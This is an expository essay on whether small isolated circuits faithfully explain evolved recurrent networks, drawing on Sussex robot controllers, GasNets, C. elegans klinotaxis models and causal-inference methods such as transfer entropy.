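# Are Small Isolated Circuits Faithful Explanations of Evolved Recurrent Networks?

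## Evolved recurrent networks and what a circuit explanation claims

An evolved recurrent network is an artificial neural network with feedback connections whose weights, and sometimes wiring, come from repeated selection and random mutation. Most neural networks today get their weights from gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces error. Researchers have evolved recurrent networks since about 1990, largely to control simulated animals and small robots, and often with only a handful of neurons. Because nobody designs the resulting network, researchers have to work out afterwards how it produces the behaviour.

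A common way to do this is to delete the units and connections that seem not to matter, draw what remains (the *reduced network*), and describe how those few parts produce the behaviour. The description is easy to follow, but researchers disagree about when it is also true of the complete network it came from (the *full network*). The disagreement comes from how evolution builds networks, how feedback changes the effect of removing a part, and how much people are claiming when they say that a circuit explains a behaviour.

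### How selection and mutation build a network

Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, used a fairly typical method. Each of their networks received a stimulus (the cue) and, after a delay with no stimulus, a second one (the probe). It had to respond with +1 if the probe was larger than the cue and −1 if it was smaller. Each network had three interconnected neurons, and a list of numbers called the genotype set all its weights and other parameters.

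The algorithm starts with a population of 100 random genotypes. It builds the network that each genotype encodes, runs it on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. The fittest genotype (the top 1 per cent) passes unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other places, the algorithm picks pairs of genotypes, favouring the fitter ones, combines each pair and mutates the offspring by adding a little random noise. Candadai and Izquierdo ran the algorithm 100 times independently, for 500 generations each, and kept the best individual from each run. This gave them 100 different networks that could do the task.

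Some algorithms also let the wiring evolve. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved robot controllers from genotypes that could grow or shrink, so units and links were added and removed over the generations.

Fitness depends only on behaviour, so the procedure doesn't reward networks for dividing functions neatly among their parts, and it doesn't remove unused parts unless the experimenter penalises them. Cliff and colleagues applied no such penalty, and they found vestigial structures that had helped in earlier generations, or at least done no harm, and that remained after later structures took over their function. They also found that once a robot could steer by vision, its touch sensors became redundant, and chance mutations turned some of the old touch units into visual processing units. A label such as "front bumper" on a diagram is therefore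 poor evidence of what a unit does.

Cliff and colleagues injected random noise into every unit, partly because they expected it to give the networks useful dynamics. They evaluated networks only with this noise present, so the evolved networks may depend on it. Testing a circuit in a noise-free simulation therefore exposes it to conditions that were absent during its evolution.

### The CTRNN equation, and why loops resist cutting

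Many of these studies use the *continuous-time recurrent neural network*, or CTRNN, a set of differential equations with one state variable per neuron:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ oⱼ + Iᵢ, with oⱼ = σ(yⱼ + θⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the internal state of neuron i, and τᵢ is its time constant, which sets how sluggishly the state changes. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and oⱼ is the output of neuron j. Iᵢ is the external input that reaches neuron i, for instance from a sensor. The bias θⱼ shifts the point at which neuron j responds, and σ is the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term −yᵢ makes the state decay towards zero when nothing drives it. (Some papers, among them *A Signal-Centric Perspective on the Evolution of Symbolic Communication* (2021), apply the activation function to the weighted sum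 instead of to each neuron's state.)

A computer solves the equations in small steps. At each step, it adds the rate of change multiplied by the step length to the current state. The sum over j may include i, so a neuron can feed its output back into its own state.

A researcher can remove neuron k by fixing its output at a constant c. In a feedforward network, where signals travel one way from input to output, the disturbance passes downstream once. In a CTRNN, it immediately shifts the rate of change of every neuron i that receives input from k by wᵢₖ(c − oₖ)/τᵢ. One step later, those neurons have slightly wrong states and send slightly wrong outputs to their own targets, including each other. Candadai and Izquierdo's comparison task lasts 20 time units at a step of 0.02, so an early error has about a thousand steps in which to fade or grow. Removing k also breaks every loop that ran through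 it. Neurons in those loops no longer receive feedback from their own earlier activity through k, so the measured damage combines the loss of k with the loss of that feedback.

Even a brief cut can cause some permanent damage. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so a neuron with a self-connection weight above 4 can, with a suitable bias and input, have two stable activity levels. Each level is an *attractor*, a state towards which activity settles. A short disturbance may push the neuron from one level to the other, where it stays even after the researcher restores everything.

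This is also how such a network remembers. During the delay in the comparison task no stimulus arrives, so only the network's own activity can carry the cue forward. Candadai and Izquierdo found that their evolved networks kept information about the cue to the end of the delay. Control networks with the same parameter values shuffled among the neurons tended to lose it, so the memory depended on which neuron had which values. A network of three neurons also has little room for a separate memory unit that could be isolated.

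Evolved controllers also usually work in a *closed loop*, where the network's outputs move a body and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next. Candadai and Izquierdo used only open-loop tasks, and point out that in a closed loop the statistics of the stimuli and of the neural activity depend on each other. Removing a neuron from a robot's controller changes where the robot drives, which changes the inputs the remaining neurons receive.

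### Circuits and the ways to score them

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections, proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Much of the current vocabulary comes from work on transformers, the architecture behind language models. Unlike evolved CTRNNs, transformers are trained by gradient descent and have no recurrent loops of the CTRNN kind. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph and a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. This definition also applies to recurrent networks, but it leaves open whether a neuron is one node or a separate node at each time step. Wang and colleagues count the same component at two positions in a text as two nodes, which would correspond to counting a neuron separately at each time step. Deleting a neuron from a diagram is less precise, since it removes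 the neuron for the whole run.

*Ablation*, called lesioning in older papers, means removing a part's influence by replacing its output with a substitute value. That value may be zero, an average, or one recorded at another time, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Isolation* means running a circuit with everything outside it removed or held at substitute values.

Ablation can be very coarse. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) took evolved networks that steered a simulated robot and scrambled either one kind of sensor input or one set of weights. Scrambling the input, recurrent or output weights significantly hurt performance, but scrambling any one kind of sensor input did not. The paper concludes that the recurrent dynamics were the key to performance. That may be right, but the sensor result would fit equally well if the sensors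 backed each other up, and scrambling them one at a time cannot distinguish these explanations.

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the isolated circuit and the full network, on a stated measure and under stated conditions. One common measure is the share of performance that the circuit recovers. In the form that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use for transformers, it is

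share recovered = (P_circuit − P_none) / (P_full − P_none)

where P_full is the full network's average score on the task, P_circuit is the score of the isolated circuit, and P_none is the score with every part ablated. If a full network scores 0.90, a dead one 0.10 and the circuit 0.74, the circuit recovers 0.64/0.80, or 80 per cent. Subtracting P_none keeps the circuit from getting credit for points that a robot would earn by standing still. The share can also pass 100 per cent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which scores circuits in a small language model on a related measure, traces values above 1 to neurons outside the circuit that on balance suppress the output.

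A circuit can recover a high share of the full network's score and still omit backups. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Either circuit alone recovers the full score, but an explanation that mentions only one omits half of the mechanism. A circuit is *complete* if it includes everything the full network uses for the behaviour, including backups. Wang and colleagues test completeness by ablating the same subset of the circuit's parts in both the isolated circuit and the full network, then comparing the scores. If the circuit is complete, the scores should match for every subset.

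Arora and colleagues use a quicker test, in which they ablate the entire circuit and check that the rest of the network can no longer do the task. This detects a fully independent duplicate, but it can miss a backup that replaces one part of the circuit and relies on the others, because ablating the whole circuit disables the backup too. Wang and colleagues found backups of roughly this kind in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When they knocked out the components that write the answer, performance fell by only 5 per cent because other components took over.

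The thorough test requires running every subset of a circuit's parts, and a circuit of n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. Wang and colleagues could only sample them, and a targeted search found subsets on which their circuit and the model differed by as much as 87 per cent of the model's original score. Analysts of small evolved networks could make more use of the networks' size, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets, few enough to run them all.

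*Minimality* means that no part of the circuit can be removed without loss. In the case of the two parallel circuits, removing a unit from one changes nothing, because the other still does the same job. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part as needed if removing it matters after some other set of parts has been removed.

In practice, sparsity, necessity and sufficiency trade off against each other. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that circuits in language models rarely have all three properties and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Whether small evolved networks do better has to be tested separately, because these figures cover only language models.

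### Three claims that often run together

Someone who presents a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour may be claiming that the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, that its outputs match the full network's, or that it works the same way as the full network.

An isolated circuit is sufficient if it can do the task, such as categorising the probes or getting the robot to its target, and a high recovered share supports that claim. Matching the full network is a different standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes how well a circuit performs a task from how closely it replicates the model's behaviour. If a full network fails on a tenth of trials, all with large cues, and its circuit fails on a tenth of trials, all with small cues, the recovered share is 1 even though the two disagree on a fifth of all trials. A circuit that outperforms its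 full network is also sufficient but unfaithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the circuit's own accuracy separately from the distance between its output distribution and the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores most of its circuits by agreement with the full model's answers, including the wrong ones.

An even stronger claim is that the explanation has *mechanistic faithfulness*, meaning that it produces the behaviour by the same steps as the full network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this explanatory faithfulness and distinguishes it from behavioural faithfulness. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a recurrent network and a feedforward chain with identical input–output behaviour at the delay at which they respond. No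 number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could tell the two apart, but recording a single internal unit did so, at odds of 20 to 1, in about 17 trials. The paper also proves that every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart of this kind at any chosen time horizon, so matching a recurrent network's outputs at one fixed delay can never establish a shared mechanism.

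Intervening on a network's internal parts could establish that a circuit explanation is faithful. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) worry about "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's workings. They require each variable in the simple explanation to correspond to something in the network, and changing the variable to have the same consequences as changing its counterpart. Their definitions allow models with cycles, so they can in principle apply to networks with feedback, though most of their examples have none.

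Suppose someone explains a network for the comparison task by saying that neuron 2 stores the cue. We can test this by showing the full network a cue of 4, setting neuron 2 at the end of the delay to the state it would have had after a cue of 8, and then presenting a probe of 5. If the explanation is right, the full network should classify the probe as smaller. A circuit can pass every test of sufficiency and output matching while the full network fails this one.

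### Four views and two points of dispute

On one view, a few units and connections, properly chosen and tested, can truly explain a network's behaviour. On a second view, what a part does depends on which other parts are present, so only ablating many parts together can measure its contribution. On a third, dynamical view, the explanation lies in the attractors and the paths that activity takes between them, which a wiring diagram does not show. On a fourth view, several different circuits may fit the same behaviour equally well, so finding one that works does not rule out the others.

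These views differ on what should replace the removed parts and on whether networks can be divided into circuits at all. The replacement matters because the retained parts have to compute with whatever they receive instead of their normal inputs. Geng and colleagues call this change of conditions context distortion, and they found that in language models it can cause a standard faithfulness metric to give the worse of two equally large circuits a higher score. In an evolved controller, the body and the environment are also part of that context.

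In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing the pieces and validating the descriptions. They argue that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons or other architectural components, partly because single neurons respond to several kinds of feature. Their evidence on artificial networks comes mainly from large trained ones and may not apply to a three-neuron controller. But the case for reduced networks depends on such a controller being at least roughly separable by unit, and researchers who emphasize joint contributions or dynamics doubt that it generally is.

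## The case for reduced networks: early analyses of evolved controllers

One argument for explaining an evolved network by a smaller one is that a particular behaviour may use only a small part of the network. Some units may be vestigial, and others may matter only in situations that the behaviour never involves, such as a collision. If a unit cannot influence the robot's motors during the behaviour, deleting it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Deleting every such unit leaves a network that contains the whole mechanism and may be small enough to follow signal by signal. This works even if evolution does not build tidy modules, as long as the analyst correctly identifies which units are idle.

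Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, at the University of Sussex, put the argument into practice in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (1992). They took two networks, C1 and C2, that had evolved separately for the same task, and worked out how each one steered a simulated robot.

### The robot, the task and the veto neuron

The robot was a cylinder with two drive wheels, each with five speeds from full reverse to full forward. It had six touch sensors (four whiskers and two bumpers) and two photoreceptors, each giving a single brightness value. The photoreceptors' direction and width of view evolved along with the network. The arena was circular and empty, with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, so the brightness at each photoreceptor depended on the robot's position and orientation.

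Robots scored by spending time near the centre:

E = Σₜ exp(−s|r(t)|²)

Here r(t) is the vector from the robot to the centre at time t, and s is a scale factor that keeps robots near the wall from scoring. Each robot had eight tests from random starting positions biased towards the wall, and its lowest score was its fitness. The group evolved eight populations of 60 genotypes for 100 generations. C1 was the best controller and C2 the second best.

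The neurons were simpler than those of a CTRNN in that they had no time constants, and every connection had a weight of 1 and the same short delay. Each unit summed its excitatory inputs. If the sum exceeded a threshold of 0.75, the unit sent a veto along its inhibitory connections. Separately, it added random noise of up to ±0.1 to the sum, halved the result and sent it along its excitatory connections, limited to between 0 and 1. A veto set the receiving unit's excitatory output to zero, but that unit could still veto others.

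This all-or-nothing inhibition makes a network easier to analyze, because a veto silences its target regardless of the target's other inputs, whereas the effect of a negative weight in a CTRNN depends on all the other inputs.

### Cutting down C1

C1 drove from the edge of the arena to the centre and then spun on the spot. Its network had 15 units, and Cliff and colleagues could not tell from the wiring diagram how it worked. They reduced the network in several steps, some safer than others.

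The analysis began with units that had no outgoing connections. Unit 0 was one of these. It could not affect the motors, so deleting it required no experiment and is valid under all conditions.

Next, they recorded every unit while the robot ran and deleted those that stayed inactive. These deletions are justified only for the conditions they recorded. A veto neuron whose excitatory output is zero may still be sending a veto, so the analyst also has to compare its summed input with the veto threshold. The group describes this check for one unit of C2.

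They also deleted the pathways that only turned the robot away after a collision, because they wanted to explain how it steered by vision. The choice is reasonable, but it narrows what the result explains. Many tests started near the wall, and only the worst of the eight scores counted, so the collision circuits may have contributed to C1's fitness.

Eleven units remained. Three were repurposed touch inputs, so the group redrew the diagram without the original input, hidden and output labels.

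Finally, they switched off the noise inside the neurons, which had obscured how the units' activities were related, but kept the noise in the robot's movements. Performance did not drop significantly, although the path looked different. The robot now approached the centre in two distinct turns, which they called A1 and A2, followed by the spin, S.

The explanation of these phases depends on unit 2, one of the former touch inputs. Bright light excites unit 2 through unit 6, and unit 2 then vetoes unit 12. Four output units drive the wheels. The left wheel's speed is the output of unit 11 minus that of unit 12, and the right wheel's speed is the output of unit 13 minus that of unit 14. The output values that Cliff and colleagues give for each phase lead to these movements:

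| Phase | Unit 2 | Left wheel (11 − 12) | Right wheel (13 − 14) | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | active | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | tight turn |
| A1 to A2 | inactive | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | brief tight turn the other way |
| A2 | active | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | wide turn towards the centre |
| S | inactive | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | spin on the spot |

Initially, the robot sees plenty of white floor and ceiling, so unit 2 is active and the robot turns tightly until it faces the dark wall. The light level drops, unit 2 turns off, and unit 12 turns on briefly, exciting units 13 and 14. This turns the robot away from the wall and back toward the light. Unit 2 turns on again and silences unit 12. Unit 14 also turns off, but unit 13 stays on because it excites itself. A1 and A2 therefore differ only in whether unit 13 is on, and the wide turn of A2 carries the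 robot to the centre. There the photoreceptors detect more of the dark walls, unit 2 turns off again, and the robot spins.

The account also covers a small imperfection in the spin: the robot drifts slightly as it turns because units 1, 8 and 10 occasionally interrupt unit 11. Brightness is almost the same throughout a fairly large zone around the centre, so the robot cannot locate the exact centre by sight. Drifting improves its chance of passing over the point where the score is highest.

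### C2, and what the comparison showed

C2 also went to the centre and stayed there, but it drove backwards and finished in small circles instead of spinning. Its photoreceptors pointed 60 degrees to either side of the robot's centre line, compared with 6 degrees in C1. The same pruning steps reduced its network from 16 units to 12.

Cliff and colleagues then deleted unit 6, because it could influence the rest of the network only by vetoing other units, and its summed input never reached the threshold in the recorded runs. They concluded that C2 steered with its right photoreceptor alone. They also redrew relay units, which they called distributors, as direct connections. A relay takes its input from one unit and passes it on at half strength, one delay later. Apart from the relay's own noise, this is equivalent to a direct connection with a weight of 0.5 and twice the usual delay. Finally,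 they replaced two parallel connections from unit 10 to unit 1 with a single connection of weight 2.

In the resulting ten-unit diagram, unit 1 matters most. When enough light reaches the right photoreceptor, unit 1 vetoes unit 15 and the robot turns tightly. Outside the central zone, turning reduces the light, which ends the veto, and the robot goes straight again. It therefore approaches the centre in a straight line with short bursts of turning. Inside the zone, the light stays bright enough for the robot to keep circling.

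Both populations began as random genotypes and evolved similar behaviour through very different mechanisms. This is probably the best evidence in the 1992 report that reducing the networks is worthwhile. Watching the robots would not have revealed the difference in mechanism, and the full wiring diagrams would have shown only that the networks differed.

However, C1 may not have been typical. Almost all the networks that Cliff and colleagues analysed had no clearly identifiable structure, and they gave C2 as a clear example. C1 interested them because unit 2 suppressed the spin during the approach. This reminded them vaguely of subsumption architectures, robot designs in which one layer of behaviour can override another, but they were careful not to make much of the resemblance.

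Both explanations also depend on the arena. C1 and C2 evolved in an arena of one size, and the brightness near the centre depends on the height of the walls relative to the width of the floor. The reduced wiring diagram does not specify this brightness, but the switch from approach to spin occurs only if it falls on the right side of a threshold.

### What the pruning left unproved

Cliff and colleagues say that their account appears to explain all of C1's observed behaviour in the absence of noise. The step-by-step explanation covers only this noise-free version, but C1 evolved with noise and behaves somewhat differently when noise is present. Random fluctuations can then switch unit 13 on or off, so the robot may change between A1 and A2 several times on its way to the centre. The group reports that unit 2 still switches the robot between approaching and spinning. That is plausible, and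 the controller was robust, since it could still approach the centre with eight times the noise it had evolved with.

For other networks, switching off the noise would have destroyed the behaviour. A month later, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, applied similar pruning to controllers with touch sensors only. Nearly all the successful networks they had studied contained what they called a generator unit, a neuron with at least three excitatory feedback loops. Within its upper and lower limits, the output O of such a unit follows

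Oₜ = k(Oₜ₋₁ + nₜ)

where nₜ is random noise between −N and N, and k is 0.5 times the number of loops. Once the output has reached its maximum of 1, it stays there as long as k(1 − N) is greater than 1. With N = 0.1, k has to exceed 1.11. Two loops give only 1, while three give 1.5. With three loops, chance fluctuations feed on themselves until the unit is fully on, usually within the time the robot takes to make a single step.

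In one controller, a generator unit held the right wheel at full speed and the left wheel at half speed, which made the robot drive in wide circles. If we set the noise to zero and start the unit at zero, the unit stays at zero, and without sensor input the robot never moves. Another controller in the same report used noise to drive an oscillation in one of its motors. Whether an analyst can safely remove the noise therefore varies from network to network, even within one research group's experiments.

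More importantly, neither report describes running a reduced network on its own in the robot. If the deleted units really were idle, the 11-unit version of C1 should reach the centre as reliably as the 15-unit version. This prediction would have been quick to test, since evolving one population took about 24 hours on a workstation and involved 60 × 100 × 8 = 48,000 test runs, or less than two seconds per run.

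Without that test, the analysis doesn't establish that the reduced network is sufficient for the behaviour, or that it matches the full network across starting positions. Both are likely for C1, because with only four units deleted, a hidden contribution is unlikely. But a unit that was quiet in the recorded runs could become active after an unusual start, and the closed loop could then magnify the difference between the two networks.

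The central claim about unit 2 also lacks a direct test, since neither report describes silencing the unit in the full C1 network. If the account is right, doing so should make the robot start spinning wherever it is, because nothing would suppress unit 12. The evidence for unit 2's role is the wiring and activity that changes at the right moments. This is stronger than correlation alone, because the connections show how unit 2 could have the effect, but weaker than seeing the robot spin when the unit is silenced.

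The touch-only analysis omits parts that the full network certainly uses. Husbands and colleagues drew the circuits for only the two sensors that the walls triggered in the run they were explaining, and they mention that similar circuits handle collisions from other angles. The diagram may be adequate for that run, but it is deliberately incomplete as an explanation of how the robot avoids walls.

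### Pattern generators and switches in GasNets

The Sussex group kept this approach when it moved to a physical robot. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) evolved a controller that approached a white paper triangle and ignored a rectangle. In *Artificial Evolution*, they drew only the "active part" of its network, which used two of the three available patches of the camera image. The robot rotated while the two patches were equally bright and drove straight when they differed, which brought it to the sloping edge of the triangle.

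A later analysis of a similar task is much more thorough. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, in *Temporally adaptive networks*, studied GasNets, recurrent networks in which some nodes also emit a simulated gas that spreads to their neighbours. The output y of each node is

yₜ = tanh(K × (sum of inputs) + b)

where b is a fixed bias and K sets how strongly the node responds to its inputs. One type of gas raises K in nearby nodes and another type lowers it, so two nodes can affect each other without any connection between them. A wiring diagram that omitted the gas would miss part of the mechanism.

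The eight-node controller had to drive a robot to a white triangle while ignoring a white square. The robot turned anticlockwise until it had scanned past the triangle, then moved forward in a gentle clockwise curve that brought it back to the target. Smith and colleagues trace this behaviour to two subnetworks.

Nodes 2 and 5 form a pattern generator. Node 2 drives the right wheel backwards and inhibits itself. At its normal K of 4, it has a resting value near −0.48, but any small deviation grows by a factor of about K(1 − y²), or roughly 3, at every step, so its output flips between positive and negative. When its output is high, it emits gas, which causes node 5 to emit gas of the other type, and that lowers node 2's K to 0.25. Deviations now shrink, and node 2 settles near −0.55. It stops emitting gas, the gas decays, K returns to 4 and the cycle repeats. Node 2 therefore switches on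 for one time step in every eight, each time stopping the right wheel and bending the robot's forward path clockwise.

Nodes 3, 6 and 7 form a switch. Nodes 6 and 7 each receive input from one point in the camera image, with node 7's point directly below node 6's. As the robot turns past the vertical edge of a square, both points become bright at about the same time. Node 6 then suppresses node 7 with gas, and the robot keeps turning. The edge of a triangle slopes, so the lower point becomes bright first. If node 7 leads by at least four time steps, it suppresses node 6 instead and turns off node 3, which had been holding the left wheel back. Node 7 also excites itself strongly enough to stay on after the light has gone. From then on, the robot drives forward and further visual input has no effect.

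Of the remaining nodes, 0 and 1 are motor nodes whose constant outputs keep both wheels driving forward. Node 4 is the only one of the eight that the network does not use. Smith and colleagues therefore made the network understandable mainly by dividing it in two, and only slightly by deleting nodes. The motor nodes also show that a node whose output never changes may still be essential, so activity traces need careful inspection.

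This account is better supported than the one for C1. It gives an equation for every node, and both subnetworks failed when Smith and colleagues disabled the gas. It also predicts that the robot should fail in specific ways, by ignoring upside-down triangles and approaching other bright shapes with suitably sloping edges. Smith and colleagues derive these failures from the analysis and do not report observing them in trials. Disabling the gas also affects both subnetworks at once, so it cannot show what each contributes when the other is intact. The two have no direct connection, but they share a body. The pattern generator interrupts the right wheel while the robot is still searching, which affects how fast the robot scans the shapes and therefore when nodes 6 and 7 receive light.

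This kind of account is harder to give when feedback is dense. Smith and colleagues compared two other controllers that told triangles from squares by timing how long the upper part of the image stayed bright. The GasNet version did this through the build-up and decay of gas. The version without gas used three fully interconnected nodes that drifted from one stable state to another in about ten time steps and back in about thirty. Smith and colleagues located the mechanism in these three nodes and identified both stable states, but they considered a full quantitative description of the movement between the states impossible.

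### Choosing the circuit first: models of worm navigation

Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, worked in the opposite order. They chose a small circuit from the wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans* and then evolved its parameters. Biologists have mapped the worm's 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections almost completely, but the map doesn't show how strong most connections are, or even whether they excite or inhibit. Izquierdo and Beer wanted to explain klinotaxis, in which the worm swings its head from side to side and gradually curves towards a higher concentration of salt.

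They selected the circuit as follows:

- **Sensory neurons:** They started from the ASE pair, because worms can still find salt after researchers destroy all the other sensory neurons of the relevant organs.
- **Motor neurons:** They ended at the SMB neurons, which set the size of the worm's side-to-side movement. This was an informed guess, as nobody had studied which motor neurons produce the gradual turns.
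- **Path length:** The paths from ASE to SMB run through 88 per cent of all the worm's neurons. Izquierdo and Beer kept only paths of length 3, the shortest limit at which every chosen sensory neuron could still reach every chosen motor neuron. This left 23 neurons.
- **Number of contacts:** They then required at least two contacts between connected neurons, on the assumption that better-connected pairs interact more strongly. Only two types of intermediate neuron, AIY and AIZ, survived.

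The final circuit had ten neurons. Earlier experiments had already linked both AIY and AIZ to klinotaxis, and the selection had not used that information, which gives it some independent support. The limits on path length and contacts are otherwise simplifying assumptions. (Automatic methods for choosing circuits score candidate parts by their effect on behaviour instead.)

Izquierdo and Beer ran their evolutionary algorithm 100 times. Seventeen runs failed to produce efficient navigation. They further analysed the networks from the 27 runs that passed a stricter threshold. These networks turned towards the salt in much the same way as real worms, although the fitness score rewarded only closeness to the peak of the gradient.

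Unlike the C1 analysis, this study runs the small circuit on its own. The result shows that this wiring is sufficient for klinotaxis in a simplified body, given suitable parameters and a head-swing rhythm that the simulation supplies as a sine wave. However, the evolutionary search tuned the parameters for this circuit with everything else absent, so the ten neurons may be doing work that a real worm spreads over many more. Izquierdo and Beer also could not measure the circuit's faithfulness, because they had no full network with known parameters to compare it with.

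The 27 networks also differed from one another. Of their 54 AIY cells, 26 responded differently to rises and falls in salt, 12 responded to both in the same way, 10 responded to only one, and 6 did not respond at all. Every AIZ cell responded differently to rises than to falls. Silencing one AIZ cell substantially impaired every network, whereas some networks still navigated after losing an AIY cell. No single subset of the four motor neurons controlled turning in all the networks. The same wiring diagram thus allowed several divisions of labour. Izquierdo and Beer proposed destroying individual AIY cells in real worms to find out which one the animal uses.

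In the follow-up *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) found that the overall flow of information was consistent across these models despite large differences in their parameters. They took this to suggest that physical connections do not necessarily predict which neurons actually influence one another. If so, counting contacts is a questionable way to decide which neurons to keep.

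Other selections of neurons can also produce klinotaxis. *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* describes a network built from neurons in previously identified functional circuits, and 108 of its 300 evolved versions met the criteria for success. Producing the behaviour is therefore not enough to identify a circuit as the worm's own.

The minimal circuit cannot reveal backup pathways either. Removing both AIY cells cuts every route from the sensory neurons to the motor neurons, so the model must fail, but a real worm might send the signal another way. Izquierdo and Beer recognised this limitation and presented the circuit as a starting point for larger models. Dropping the two-contact requirement alone would add 13 neurons and 18 feedforward paths between ASE and SMB.

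## Automatic selection of circuits in recurrent networks

The Sussex group decided which units to delete by studying wiring diagrams and activity traces, and Izquierdo and Beer chose their worm circuit by path length and number of contacts. An algorithm replaces these judgements by scoring each unit or connection and applying a rule for how high a part must score to be kept. Some algorithms calculate the scores from recordings of the intact network. Others change one part at a time and measure the effect on the output. Recording doesn't disturb the network, but it only shows which activities are correlated, and two units can be correlated without one driving the other.

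### Selection from recorded activity

*Granger causality* is a statistical test for whether one signal helps to predict another. To test whether unit X influences unit Y, an analyst fits a regression that predicts Y from the past of both:

Yₜ₊₁ = Σₖ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ bₖXₜ₋ₖ + error

The analyst then refits the model without the X terms. If including X makes the errors significantly smaller, X is said to Granger-cause Y, and the algorithm draws an arrow from X to Y.

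The neuroscientist Anil Seth applied this test to networks that a genetic algorithm had evolved to keep a simulated head and eye fixed on a target. He inferred the arrows from activity recorded during the behaviour and compared them with the evolved wiring. These causal networks reliably predicted what happened when he lesioned the evolved networks. This is good evidence for the method because the lesions tested the arrows independently of the recordings, but the model was simple.

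Seth and Edelman (2007), in *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations*, introduced the term *causal core* for the set of interactions that are causally significant for a chosen output, as judged by Granger causality. They applied the method to Darwin X, a robotic device controlled by a simulated hippocampus and surrounding areas, whose network learned a navigation task but did not evolve. As the device learned, specific causal cores emerged from a large and variable repertoire of interactions. The method requires extensive knowledge of the network's connections and activity, which is rarely available for a brain but always available for a simulated controller. A causal core could therefore serve as a candidate circuit for an evolved network, although its definition does not guarantee that it would work in isolation.

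Robust networks are hard to analyse this way. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding by Kispersky and colleagues that the mechanisms that make neural circuits robust also cause Granger analysis to fail. This could happen, for example, if a circuit compensates for fluctuations in a neuron, so that they have little effect on the rest of the circuit's activity. Evolution with noise, as in the Sussex experiments, may favour such compensation.

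Results from real brains are also discouraging. *State-Dependent Organization of Microscale Functional Circuitry in Visual Cortex* (2026) inferred connections from recordings of more than 57,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and compared them with the wiring visible under an electron microscope. It reports that pairs linked by Granger causality were only 1.1 times as likely to share a synapse as unlinked pairs. With a newer method designed for neural time series, the ratio was 3.6. Cortex is much harder to analyze than a small controller because many of the neurons that influence a given pair are not recorded.

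### A test of transfer entropy in evolved circuits

*Transfer entropy* is a more general measure that doesn't assume a linear relationship. It is the amount, in bits, by which X's past reduces uncertainty about Y's next state once Y's own past is known:

TE(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y and past of X)

Here H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) tested how well transfer entropy recovers the real influences in evolved networks. Their networks, called Markov Brains, had 16 neurons that were either on or off. Logic gates with two inputs and one output set each neuron's next state, and a neuron could feed back into itself. The genome encoded the gates and the wiring.

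Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 populations of networks for each of two tasks over 10,000 generations and analysed the networks that achieved perfect scores. The first task was to classify the direction of motion from two light sensors read at two successive steps. The second was to work out which of five directions a sound came from, using the delay between two ears. To establish which neurons actually influenced which, the researchers combined the wiring with a logic table covering all 2¹⁶ states of each network. They then measured transfer entropy between every pair of neurons and counted any value above zero as a detected influence.

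| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with perfect scores | 98 | 71 |
| Real influences detected, per network | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False detections, per network | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of real influences detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of absent influences wrongly detected | 6.4% | 15.0% |

The last row makes the method look better than it is. Most pairs of neurons don't influence each other, so even a low error rate produces many false influences. In both tasks, more than half of the detected influences were false. A stricter threshold removes some of these, but also some real ones. The conditions were close to ideal, since the neurons had no noise and Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded all of them under every possible input.

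Transfer entropy can miss a real connection when two inputs act jointly. Suppose neuron Z turns on only when exactly one of neurons X and Y was on (exclusive or, XOR). If X and Y are each on half the time at random, knowing either one alone still leaves Z at 50:50. The transfer entropy from each is therefore zero, even though together they determine Z completely. Transfer entropy misses less with an AND gate, which requires both inputs to be on. The gate's output has an entropy of 0.81 bits, of which each input accounts for 0.31, leaving 0.19 unexplained.

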